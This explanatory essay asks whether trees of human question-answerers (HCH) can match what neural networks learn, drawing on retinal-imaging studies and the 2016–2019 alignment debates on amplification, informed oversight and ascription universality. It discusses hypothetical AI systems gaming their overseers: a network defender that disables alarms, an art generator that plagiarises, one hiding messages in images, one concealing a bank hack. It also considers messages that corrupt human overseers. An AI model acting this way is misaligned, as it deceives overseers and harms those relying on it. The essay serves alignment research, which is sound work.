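# Can a tree of human question-answerers match knowledge learned by neural networks?

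## The question and the terms it needs

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised way of answering questions that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out in *Humans consulting HCH* (2016). A person receives a question and may put smaller questions to copies of the same person, who may consult further copies, so that the people form a tree. Under some plans for supervising AI systems, developers would train a model to give the answers that the tree would give, or reward it for work that the tree would approve. Neural networks learn from examples and can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words. Where the tree lacks such a pattern, a supervisor modelled on the tree lacks knowledge that the system it supervises has. Researchers have disagreed since the late 2010s about whether a large enough tree can always match what neural networks learn.

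### A photograph that doctors could not read

For example, in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) used photographs of the retina (the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye) from 284,335 patients to train neural networks to predict, among other things, a patient's sex. On two separate groups of patients, the networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. This means that if someone picks one man's photograph and one woman's at random, the networks rate the man's as more likely to be male about 97 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing.

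In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, about what they would get by guessing. This is the same pairwise choice that AUC describes, so the two figures are on the same scale, although the photographs came from different patients.

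Nobody specified which features of the photographs the networks should use. Each network is a long series of arithmetic operations on the pixel values, and its output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The design that Poplin and colleagues used has 22 million weights, which start at random values. For each training photograph, a program compares the network's output with the sex on the patient's record and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If L is the error and w is one weight, the new value of the weight is w − η ∂L/∂w, where the small number η sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. After many repetitions, the network predicts sex well on photographs outside the training set. The result of training is a list of 22 million numbers, with no statement in words about eyes.

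Researchers have tried to work backwards from the numbers, often with heat maps that mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. For predictions of sex, Poplin and colleagues' maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* that a heat map marks a region without showing which of its features matters. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind the prediction as elusive.

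Suppose that a tree of people gets the same photograph. The person at the top might ask one copy how wide the blood vessels are and another how sharp the edge of the optic disc looks, and those copies might hand out small patches of the image to others. Their answers would give a careful description of the image, but somebody would still need a rule for getting from that description to "male" or "female". As late as 2021, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues wrote in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that clinicians were unaware of any distinct differences between male and female retinas. Adding more copies of a person who lacks the rule does not obviously help. If the copies also had thousands of labelled photographs, they could look for a rule, but that would be a research project and might well fail.

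Chest X-rays raise the same problem as retinal images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99, a task that radiologists widely assume to be almost impossible. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. In most of their tests, one ninth of the image served nearly as well as the whole. One person could easily examine a patch of that size, so cutting the image into pieces would not remove the difficulty, because people can look at the relevant piece without knowing what in it matters.

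### From a tree of people to a trained model

Christiano's definition of HCH starts with a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Because the definition refers to itself, it expands into the tree, in which Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, without limit. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise account he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", and admitted that it had plenty of problems.

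A question tree is any arrangement that splits a question into subquestions and combines the answers. Each person in the tree answers one question and is called a node. Ought, a research organisation that worked on delegating reasoning to many people, describes finite versions in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, in which each worker has 15 minutes. Its example is multiplying 351 by 5,019. A worker who finds this too hard can ask one copy of themselves for 300 × 5,019 and another for 51 × 5,019. The copies reply with 1,505,700 and 255,969, which the worker adds to get 1,761,669. The copy with the second product can split it again. HCH is the limiting case in which the number of workers is unlimited.

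The work a finite tree requires grows quickly with depth. If each person asks ten subquestions and the tree runs four levels below the root, answering one question takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 consultations. At 15 minutes each, that is about 2,800 hours, or roughly sixteen months of full-time work for one person. If everyone on a level works at the same time, the answer could arrive in 75 minutes, because any path from the root to the bottom passes through only five people, but the total work stays the same. Each further level multiplies that total by about ten.

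So nobody proposes to staff the tree. It serves as a target for training, and the route to it alternates two steps. Amplification makes a stronger question-answerer by letting a person consult many copies of a weaker one. Distillation trains a single model to give the answers that the amplified system would give, so that one fast model replaces a person and a crowd of helpers. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the plan, puts the procedure in one line. If H is the person and A[n] the model after n rounds, then

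A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

The model A[1] imitates a person whose only help is a simple starting model. A[2] imitates a person who consults copies of A[1], so it stands in for a tree one level deeper. After five rounds the model stands in for the tree of 11,111 people, but collecting each training example takes at most one person, 15 minutes and ten calls to the previous model. However, each distillation can introduce errors, and the next round builds on them. Exact HCH would take infinitely many training steps, as a reader points out in a comment below Christiano's post.

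Imitation is one way to use the tree. Christiano also described another, in which the model learns to produce the output that the person would rate most highly after consulting the system. Here the person and the helpers act as an overseer, meaning the person or system that judges a model's outputs during training or use. In 2016 he guessed that the version trained on ratings could probably be as capable as the learning algorithm underneath it, and that the version trained to predict a person's answers probably could not, but he did not claim that either would be.

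According to the critique, one of the plan's assumptions is that at least some experts can reach arbitrarily high capability at the task by repeating the amplification step. The retinal photographs give some reason to doubt this. More helpers would let a person do a longer multiplication, but it is much harder to see what they add when none of them knows what to look for in the photographs.

### Knowledge that nobody has stated

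Philosophers described this kind of ability long before neural networks were trained to have it. Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. His usual example was recognising a face among thousands without being able to say how. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, and argued that skill does not consist in consulting rules.

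Opaque knowledge is knowledge that is evident in a system's behavior but that neither the system nor anyone else has stated in words. Saying that a network "knows" a patient's sex means only that its outputs reliably vary with the patient's sex. It doesn't imply that the network has beliefs or experiences.

People have opaque knowledge too, and a tree of people can use it. A doctor who can spot a diseased retina at a glance can use that skill at her node even if she can't explain it. The problem is knowledge that the network has learned but nobody in the tree has.

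Knowledge can be "opaque" even if someone could later state it. In a 2023 experiment, Delavari and colleagues trained their own network to tell male from female retinas and made pictures of the patterns it responded to most strongly. They used the pictures to propose 14 differences between the sexes. Nine held up on new photographs, and five of those held up again on a further set: in men the blood vessels have more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, they cover more of one quadrant of the retina, and the area around the optic disc is darker. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice with these features, the ophthalmologists' score rose from 51.6% to 65.9%. Thirty-one people with no experience of such photographs improved just as much. Delavari and colleagues compare this with the sexing of day-old chicks, where novices caught up with professionals with many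 years' experience once someone told them which feature to look at.

The researchers suggest that the doctors learned everything the study had extracted from their network, which had an AUC of 0.73. That seems fair as far as it goes, but this network had learned from a few thousand photographs, while the one that reached 0.97 had learned from nearly 1.8 million. Most of the performance gap between guessing and the best network still has no explanation in words.

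### Four things that "match" can mean

Saying that the tree can match the network might mean that people can carry out the network's arithmetic by hand, give equally good answers, check the network's answers, or know what the network has learned. A tree might do some of these but not others.

People could carry out the arithmetic in principle. Ought observes that a tree of workers becomes computationally universal, meaning it can run any program, once the workers can pass each other pointers, which are labels for pieces of data that a person can hand on without opening. Each worker only has to perform one step of a simple computer. A network of the retinal kind applies the same weights at many places in the image, and Poplin and colleagues averaged ten networks, so 10^11 multiplications and additions is a reasonable round figure for one photograph. At ten seconds each, they take 10^12 seconds,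 or about 32,000 years of work without a break. If each person works for 15 minutes and does 90 operations, the job needs 1.1 billion consultations. Ignoring the time people spend passing numbers around, that is the size of a tree with ten subquestions per node and nine levels below the root. Staffing such a tree would be wildly impractical, but the definition of HCH allows it because it sets no upper limit on size.

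This settles very little, though. The people in such a tree only multiply and add. None of them needs to know that the numbers describe an eye, and when the tree outputs "male", none of them learns why. The knowledge also came from outside the tree, since somebody had to supply the 22 million weights. The tree could in principle produce the weights itself by doing gradient descent by hand, although one pass through the 1.8 million training photographs for a single network would take something like 17 billion years at the same pace. Its members would then have weights that work but that they cannot interpret, just like the people who trained the network on computers. There is also a safety problem. If a network's outputs are deceptive or harmful, a faithful hand calculation reproduces them, because the people doing it have set their own judgment aside.

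Requiring equally good answers is a weaker demand in one respect, since the tree may reach them by any route, and a simple test can measure success. People working from features they can name still fall short. Korot and colleagues report an AUC of 0.93 for their network, against 0.78 for an earlier statistical model that used features chosen by humans, such as the angles of the retinal vessels. Even with equal scores, each method could pick up something the other misses, because two methods can each be right nine times in ten but go wrong on different patients.

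Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm in a minute or two that 351 × 5,019 makes 1,761,669, but finding those two factors from the product takes longer. An overseer who can check a model's answers therefore need not be as clever as the model. But this works only where the answer comes with something to check, and the retinal network gives a label without any working. The overseer can use an outside record instead, provided that the record is sound. In the test set of Korot and colleagues, one patient's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex. The network's output for that patient's photograph matched the genetic sex, but the scoring counted it as a mistake. One photograph is no evidence of special insight, since a random guess would have matched the genetic sex half the time. Still, an overseer with only the record would have changed an output that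 was right by the genetic test.

Knowing what the network knows requires more than any of this. The tree must be able to find out whatever information shapes the network's output, understand what that information is relevant to, and use it to answer its own questions. For example, a tree that knew what the retinal network knows could say which features made this patient look male and judge whether a disease that alters those features makes the answer unreliable.

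Oversight depends on this last sense because training rewards what the overseer can see. Suppose a model proposes treatments from scans, and in one scan it has detected a sign that its proposed treatment will injure the patient. The overseer cannot see the sign, finds the proposal sensible and gives it a high mark. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights so that similar proposals become more likely. Running the model's arithmetic by hand would not have exposed the danger, and a good average score on past patients might have hidden it. Waiting for the outcome would expose it, but only after the patient had been injured. Christiano's plan therefore needs informed oversight, in which the overseer can find out everything the model knows about how good a proposed action is. In 2019 he proposed a general definition of a system capable of this, which he called ascription universality. Eliezer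 Yudkowsky, an early critic of the plan, had already doubted that many small pieces of human thought would add up to such a system.

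## 2016 to 2018: The overseer's need to know, and the first objections

Christiano illustrated the informed oversight problem in 2016 with an AI system that makes art. The overseer wants original pictures and gives high marks to pictures that look original. Suppose the system copies a painting the overseer has never seen. The overseer may know far more about art than the system does and still reward the copy, because it doesn't know where the picture came from.

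Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article on a website for explanations of alignment ideas, states the problem more exactly. A weak agent chooses an action y, whose true value to the overseer is U(y). The overseer can only estimate that value, and it pays out its estimate, B(y), as the reward. Training pushes the agent towards the actions that it expects to earn the most. This does no harm as long as the agent cannot foresee any error in the overseer's estimate. If E stands for what the agent expects given everything it knows, the condition is

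E[B(y)] = E[U(y)] for every action y,

and the action with the highest expected reward is then also the one with the highest expected value. The copied painting breaks this condition. Say that the system can make an original picture that is worth 6 and will get a mark of 6, or copy an obscure masterpiece that is worth nothing as original art and will get a 9. The agent can foresee the nine-point error, and it earns more by copying.

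A more intelligent overseer may still have this problem, because the agent may have had thoughts while choosing its action that the overseer never had. Arbital's simplest example is a sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The agent solves it but gives the overseer only some of the numbers. The overseer can find other solutions, but most of them conflict with the agent's numbers, so it can't tell whether those numbers belong to any full solution.

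In the sudoku case, the agent can show that its answer is right by giving the rest of its solution. The problem is harder if the overseer wants pictures of cats with no message hidden in the pixels. Anyone who knows how to extract a message can prove that a picture is bad, but there is no equally short proof that a picture is clean. An overseer that can't tell the difference has to give every picture the same mark, so the agent gains nothing by leaving messages out. A commenter on the article asks how an overseer could get the arguments against an action, which is a problem when the agent that knows them also earns the reward.

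Arbital's article considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes along with its action. That would help only if the overseer understood how the agent's mind was built.

### Protecting a computer network

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who questioned Christiano's plan in several long discussions, asked for a case with higher stakes than plagiarised art, and Christiano gave the example of an AI system that defends a computer network.

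The owner of the network gives the system a high reward whenever it looks as though no attack has taken place. Training therefore favours any action that convinces the owner that there was no attack. Keeping attackers out has this effect, but so does disabling whatever the owner would have used to detect them. Seeing everything the system sees doesn't help the owner much, because a stream of bits crossing an interface can look innocuous and still cause a great deal of trouble. The owner would have to understand the bits as well as the system does. Christiano said the same argument applies to an assistant whose job is to acquire resources, since it could convince its owner that he has resources he doesn't have.

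In a later exchange, Dai proposed several remedies. One was to give a low mark to any action whose rationale the overseer can't follow. The agent would then be no better than its overseer, but further rounds of amplification could improve both. Christiano answered that some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he thought it plausible that human intelligence itself depends on regularities that are similarly hard to discover. An overseer that rejects such actions doesn't get their benefits. By the time amplification lets the overseer understand one of them, the agent could have found better ones whose reasons are even harder to discover.

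Alternatively, the overseer could accept an action because it has worked before. The owner of the network did this and was fooled. The defences seemed to work because the alarms stayed silent, but the system had disabled the alarms. So an overseer can be fooled if it rewards actions it doesn't understand, but it gives up performance if it refuses to reward them.

Christiano did not think it acceptable to give up performance for safety, because he wanted a competitive method, meaning one that performs about as well, at about the same cost, as the unsafe method it would replace. Otherwise, other developers would have a reason to use the unsafe one. He told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach. The overseer can be expensive if developers consult it rarely. For example, if it costs ten times as much to run as the agent, developers can have it judge fewer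 than one in ten of the agent's actions. But this saves money only on judging, and the agent will still perform worse if the overseer rejects its best ideas.

Dai also suggested that the agent could explain its reasons. Christiano saw two difficulties. First, the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and the agent has no incentive to give one. Another system could be trained to argue against the agent, as in the proposal called debate, but whether debate works is a separate question. Second, an agent can know something because of complicated regularities in its training data, and a hint may not be enough to convey them. The retinal network, which outputs only a label, is an extreme case.

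Dai guessed that the overseer was at a disadvantage because it had no memory of past examples, whereas every example had left some trace in the agent's weights. Perhaps the overseer could study the training data too. Christiano agreed that access to the data was a reason to think informed oversight might be possible, but he didn't think it solved the problem. Gradient descent can give the agent a good deal of ability to reason about the world, while the overseer would look for patterns in the same data by some explicit procedure. Christiano wrote that it was "very non-obvious" what would guarantee that this procedure captures everything the agent was able to learn.

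Some of Dai's questions also challenged the contrast between the agent and the overseer. Christiano had said that when an overseer makes sophisticated decisions itself, it understands why they work, unless it gets lucky or runs a very powerful search. He later allowed that an overseer sometimes expects an action to go well only because similar actions have gone well before, and that this kind of reasoning is too important to leave out. Dai pointed out that a person working alone could then make the network defender's mistake. Someone with a faulty attack detector tries various measures, happens on one that merely fools the detector, and then uses it much more.

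This seems right, and it means the person and the agent differ only in degree. A person who tries a few dozen measures probably won't fool a good detector by accident. Training tries vastly more possibilities and keeps whatever scores well, so it is much more likely to find the detector's weak spots. But a tree of people that learned from results on the same scale would face the same danger. The people in the tree are safer only to the extent that they act on reasons they understand, and to that extent they can't use methods that work for reasons unknown to them.

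### A bureaucracy in which nobody sees the whole

In a critique he wrote in March 2018, Yudkowsky asked how a tree of ordinary people would come to understand anything difficult at all, a more basic question than whether it would know everything a trained model knows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published the critique that year with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky's general complaint was that Christiano could answer each objection separately, but the answers didn't seem to fit together into one concrete design that worked.

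In their conversations, Christiano had described people who each live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other workers, with nobody knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky named this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and people outside the room receive replies that read like a Chinese speaker's. Searle used the example to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person inside does not. He was interested in what this means for the person, who has no say in what arrives if the room orders a meal in Chinese.

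He argued that the same would be true of good intentions. A worker's good intentions can only guide what the worker understands. If the bureaucracy as a whole understands something that none of its members do, their good intentions don't guide that part of its thinking. Letting the workers break the rules whenever they saw fit wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell which steps served a good purpose and which served a bad one.

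Christiano replied that he had never relied on the idea that a system made of well-meaning parts must itself be well-meaning. He thought systems go wrong because something in them optimises for results that nobody wanted. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no such optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and then repeat. He agreed that a group of well-meaning people could collectively carry out harmful optimisation, in which case the plan would have failed.

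This is a reasonable answer to the worry about intentions, but it makes the worry about understanding more pressing. A tree can easily gain ability if its members run a powerful program they don't understand, for example by carrying out a neural network's arithmetic by hand. Christiano's rule excludes any such program that might be optimising for the wrong thing. That leaves work that people can split up while still understanding the pieces. Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work", meaning how much can be done this way.

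### From arithmetic to Hessian-free optimisation in one-day shifts

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something the tree could not do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. The method takes account of how the slope of the error changes, without writing out the full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian. For a network with 22 million weights, that table would have about 480 trillion entries.

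The workers in his challenge are clever but start out knowing only concrete arithmetic. Each can run for at most one day in total, long enough to get as far as understanding algebra. They may not operate a machine that runs a more intelligent program. The challenge is to explain how they could ever arrive at the invention.

Yudkowsky admitted that hardly anyone used the method any more. He picked it because he couldn't think of an everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for an engineer to use it. Second derivatives alone would have been too easy, since people can think of them as acceleration. Even if a good comparison for the whole method exists, someone who doesn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to find it.

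Workers can leave notes, and real research groups also depend on what earlier people wrote down. But every new worker starts the day knowing arithmetic but no calculus, so if a note takes three weeks of study to understand, no worker will ever understand it, however many workers there are. Someone who also has only a day would have to break those three weeks of study into pieces that each make sense on their own to people who know no calculus. Yudkowsky saw no way for this to happen unless the workers became like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

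As Yudkowsky understood it, the one-day limit came from the training method, because developers can't collect enough examples of human work if each takes a month. He thought a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, although it might still go wrong. He was far less hopeful about the version he believed Christiano had in mind, in which the first workers would be less capable than an average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

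Christiano replied by proposing to run the experiment, though not with the literal invention, since developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought trees could do things that looked even harder to him, but he didn't know what Yudkowsky would count as harder, so he first wanted to find simple, concrete tasks on which their predictions differed. This left part of the objection unanswered, because Christiano did not describe how one-day workers would get from arithmetic to calculus. He expected that there was a way and Yudkowsky disagreed, but neither had evidence from an actual tree. Several groups later tested question trees with people and models.

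### The Go player that stops improving

Christiano often used AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, as a model of amplification. A neural network suggests moves. A search program then plays out many possible continuations from those moves and finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Developers train the network to suggest these better moves directly, and the next search starts from the improved network. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation.

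Yudkowsky accepted this account of AlphaGo but thought that its success depended on having rules that determine who has won at the end of every game, which the human version lacks. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. A commenter on the post argued, similarly to Yudkowsky, that if anything in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, corresponds to the person in the tree, it is a fixed calculation that sees the entire board and never makes a mistake about the result.

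So Yudkowsky described a different Go player, a neural network that chooses somewhat better moves if it runs for longer, with nothing outside the network to evaluate them. A developer trains a second network to jump directly to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, then to the state it reaches after another 200 steps from there, and so on. If the original network could improve forever, this would produce better and better play. But if it settles on a mediocre move and stops improving, each new round only reaches the same move more quickly, and nothing in the procedure can reveal that the move is mediocre. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the thing being amplified could already become very smart given unlimited running time.

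Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he believed that people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person had only a short time to think.

That may be true of questions people can settle by thinking, but it is less convincing for the retinal photographs. Ophthalmologists who guess at chance level have no reason to do better after thinking about a single photograph for a thousand years. A tree that also had the patients' records could test one rule after another, but it would then be learning from data, and Christiano's own doubt about explicit procedures would apply.

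### Why imitation does not remove the need

One way around the overseer's ignorance would be to avoid rewards and train the model only to imitate people. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting part of the plan, and he explained its appeal with the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. A developer can easily check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else. Yudkowsky imagined one that also uses the computer's memory chips to transmit mobile phone signals. A reward for solving cubes would not discourage the hidden transmitter, but an exact imitation of a decent programmer would leave it out for the same reason the programmer would.

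But exact imitation is harder to achieve than high performance. Yudkowsky's example was Shusaku, a famous Go player of the nineteenth century. Building a program whose games a scholar can't tell from Shusaku's is harder than building one that would beat him. And if the imitation only has to be good enough that people can't spot the difference, it could contain any harmful feature that people can't spot, such as the hidden transmitter.

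Christiano agreed with all of this and said that he was counting on informed oversight, not perfect imitation. A smarter overseer, built by amplification, would get some insight into the weaker model's thinking, perhaps by sharing weights with it, and would notice that the program had an undesirable side effect. Christiano would also need techniques to keep the model from failing badly in rare situations. If someone persuaded him that either informed oversight or these techniques were impossible, he wrote, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. So the imitation version of the plan also depends on the overseer's knowledge.

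### Translating a sentence that nobody may read

Splitting up a task can also make a tree lose abilities that people have. This objection comes partly from Christiano, whose *Universality and security amplification* explains why he might want to keep each person's question very short. Some messages, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group, could make a person stop cooperating. Consulting ten copies of the person doesn't protect against this, because the argument will persuade all ten. If everyone in the tree sees only short, simple questions, there are few enough possible questions to search for dangerous ones in advance.

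For this search, he estimated that someone writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce two million. He guessed that they would find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as often by concentrating on questions that look dangerous as by picking at random. He therefore thought it feasible to check that 10^8 random questions contain no attack, and he felt fairly safe relying on that, but quite unsafe about 10^30.

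For the scheme to work, splitting a question has to produce simpler questions. Christiano measured the complexity of a question Q as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a certain well-meaning random procedure would come up with Q. Half of the time, the procedure picks a random question and then picks one of its N subquestions. Many different questions can lead to the same subquestion. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. If the questions that lead to a subquestion Q′ have a total probability of S, then

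µ(Q′) > S / 2N.

With 16 subquestions per question, 2N is 32. So if the original question accounts for less than 1/32 of S, the subquestion is more probable than the original and therefore simpler. In other words, a person who sees only the subquestion must have less than about a one-in-32 chance of guessing the original, so the subquestion must leave out at least five bits of information about it. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one. But in any version of the idea, the tree becomes safer because each person sees less of the context.

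But some skills need the context. Christiano credits Dai with the example of translation. A bilingual person has seen a huge number of French sentences alongside their English meanings and has learned to translate between them. They may be able to use this skill only by reading a sentence and seeing what comes to mind, so they can't hand out parts of it to other people. Christiano proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway and accepted that "we will lose certain abilities as we apply amplification." No translator would see the whole sentence, and the translation would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might not know any French and would have to rely on advice such as looking words up in a dictionary.

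He called the person who is left an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common questions. A billion is small in this setting, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^12 three-word strings, a thousand times as many. The usual names for the two designs come from *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, by William Saunders, who took part in these discussions. A high-bandwidth overseer can take in a large input at once, while a low-bandwidth overseer sees only small ones.

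Christiano thought the loss might be tolerable. Given the right facts, enough copies of the impoverished overseer might still be able to reason their way to almost anything, and they could get those facts from outside, including from human experts. A trained model could then store what the group had learned in a form as rich as any other model's. He acknowledged that, for lack of expertise, the group could never solve some problems, including some that a single person can solve.

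Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) argued that the loss would go well beyond translation. Splitting a task sensibly is a skill. The person has to work out what the request means, what the user would object to, and how to keep the user in control, which is roughly what "corrigibility" means in the title. Much of this knowledge may be like the knowledge of French, which a person can draw on only when they see a complete request in its context. For example, people who know a language poorly often don't notice that a sentence has a second meaning. Dai expected an overseer restricted to small pieces to take requests too literally without realising it.

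He didn't think learning from outside experts would solve this. The system could ask experts about large and complicated cases, but that might expose them to the kind of message that corrupts people. If it asked them only small questions, it wouldn't get the information it needed. He also wondered what the low-level workers were contributing if they could only carry out literal instructions and the real knowledge came from somewhere else.

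Christiano answered by separating mistakes from disloyalty. Dai had imagined an AI system that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know its owner would disapprove. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a reasonably competent system would avoid. He was more concerned about a system that hides the hack because it knows its owner would otherwise correct it. A tree that had lost some of its people's tacit skill would make more mistakes, but it might still try to help and accept correction.

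The distinction is fair and protects part of the plan, but it doesn't protect informed oversight. An overseer that has to catch a trained model's harmful actions needs to recognise them, and failing to recognise one is a failure of competence. Christiano gave half of his $10,000 prize to Dai's post and the discussion around it. In *Prize for probable problems*, he had already listed possible reasons his approach might fail, including that important parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and yet impossible to split up safely.

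Another prize, of $3,000, went to a commenter who doubted that small inputs would provide the intended safety. Because such a tree can still run any program, it can run a harmful one that someone hid in the original question. Nobody in the tree would see enough of the program to become suspicious, so protecting each person might make the whole system easier to attack.

### A trick that nobody can ask for

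Dai raised the same problem about creative insight. Someone works on a problem for hours or years, and then a solution appears out of nowhere. People can't report the search that produced it, so Dai asked how they could divide that search among helpers. Christiano agreed that this was the same case as translation. He replied that he was only trying to match certain methods of machine learning, and that skills copied from human experts were a separate matter with dangers of their own. This narrower comparison still includes everything that a rival system learns through its own training. Dai then asked how the tree could match a system that becomes creative through trial and error.

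Christiano thought the tree could do the same search that training does, one round at a time, as AlphaZero does. Dai wasn't convinced, and gave a small example of the difficulty. Suppose the task is to find a string of 20 zeros and ones that passes a test, and the test depends on another string, t. Trying every possibility takes up to 2^20 attempts, or about a million. After some training, the model has learned that the first digit of the answer is nearly always 0 if t contains an even number of ones, and 1 if it contains an odd number.

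Now the tree needs a string of 21 digits. The obvious way to split the task is to ask one copy of the model for an answer that starts with 0 and another for an answer that starts with 1. Each copy has 20 digits left to find, and the trick concerns only the digit the question has already fixed, so each copy may need a million attempts. The model has learned a trick that would halve the work, but the tree gets no benefit from it, because the model can't state the trick and none of the questions call for it.

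Another commenter suggested first asking how likely a search that starts with 0 is to succeed. If the model has practised such questions on shorter strings, its answer will reflect the trick, and the tree can search the more promising half first. AlphaGo similarly uses a network that estimates the chance of winning. Nobody has to put the trick into words, so a tree can sometimes use opaque knowledge as long as someone knows which question to ask.

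Dai replied that this works only if the trick has the right form and people know what that form is. If the model has instead learned to run some procedure on t that produces a list of complete guesses, asking about the first digit may reveal very little. The commenter answered that the search can keep growing from round to round if enough tricks carry over to larger problems, even if some don't. He wasn't sure this fully solved the problem, and he suggested looking for a concrete task that people can do but where the tricks learned from small cases don't carry over to large ones.

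## 2019: A definition of knowing all that another system knows

Dai, Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued about whether a tree of people could know everything a trained model knows, without defining precisely what that would mean. Christiano proposed a definition in January 2019, in *Towards formalizing universality*. He called the property ascription universality, an awkward name he chose partly to show that the definition was preliminary. He thought the safety of his plan depended largely on whether HCH has this property.

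Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if we would always go by its beliefs, even after hearing the beliefs of any computation simple enough for the system to compete with. To make this precise, Christiano needed a way to tell what the system believes, a way to tell what a computation believes, and a test of which is better informed.

### Ascribing beliefs

One can determine what a question-answering system, such as a tree of people, believes by asking it. If someone asks the tree whether there are infinitely many twin primes and it answers "probably", that is its belief. This wouldn't work for someone who speaks only Spanish or someone who lies. But it suits an overseer, because knowledge that an overseer won't give when asked is of no use to the people relying on it.

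The other computation, C, can be any program, including one that doesn't answer questions. If C plays chess, we can assume it is trying to win and work out what it would have to believe for its moves to make sense. If C outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, we can say C knows the number is prime. Christiano wasn't sure anyone could make this last method precise, since it depends on what would have happened if a mathematical truth had been false. We can also ascribe beliefs to one part of C, such as the part that arranges data in memory.

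These methods can disagree. A chess program that gives up its queen may be trying to win and believe that the sacrifice works, or it may be trying to play like a human and believe that a human would give up the queen here. Christiano required the tree to compete with the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C, without trying to settle which beliefs C really has. The methods don't have to be usable in practice, because they only define what the tree has to match.

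### The dominance condition

The tree cannot be required to give more accurate estimates on every question. No system could meet that standard, because even learning a true fact makes some estimates worse. A doctor who hears that a patient fell on her wrist will raise his estimate of the chance of a fracture. If the wrist turns out to be only sprained, his new estimate is less accurate than his old one, although he is better informed.

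Christiano therefore made the comparison from the viewpoint of a third party, which can be ourselves. One set of beliefs dominates another, in our view, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. E stands for what we expect, E₁ for what the tree expects and E₂ for what the network expects. In a medical case, X could be 1 if a patient's wrist is fractured and 0 if it isn't, so that E₁[X] is the probability of a fracture according to the tree. Φ(E₁, E₂) is some piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is our estimate of X once we have this information, and the right side is what we then expect the tree's estimate to be.

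Suppose we learn that the tree's probability of a fracture is 0.8 and the network's is 0.3. The right side is 0.8, so the condition holds only if we also expect 0.8. If we would have accepted 0.8 from the tree alone, but settle on 0.6 after hearing the network's estimate too, then we think the network knows something the tree doesn't.

Φ can also be vaguer. We might learn only that the tree's estimate is at least 0.5 higher than the network's. If we then think that the tree's estimate is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, we must again expect 0.8. Christiano called Φ nice if it is simple to define and can be established from a finite number of the two systems' answers, each known only approximately.

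Moving everything to one side gives E[X − E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = 0, which means that nothing we could learn about the two sets of beliefs would let us predict which way the tree will be wrong. In the case of the copied painting, the overseer did not dominate the system, because someone who knew what the system knew could predict that the overseer would overvalue the picture. The definition therefore bears on informed oversight.

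The tree epistemically dominates C if the condition holds whichever reasonable method is used to ascribe beliefs to C. No single tree can dominate every computation, because computations can have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore considered a family of question-answerers, written A[C], whose resources depend on the complexity of C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He hoped A[C] would need only slightly more power than C.

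### Luck, and heuristics that work

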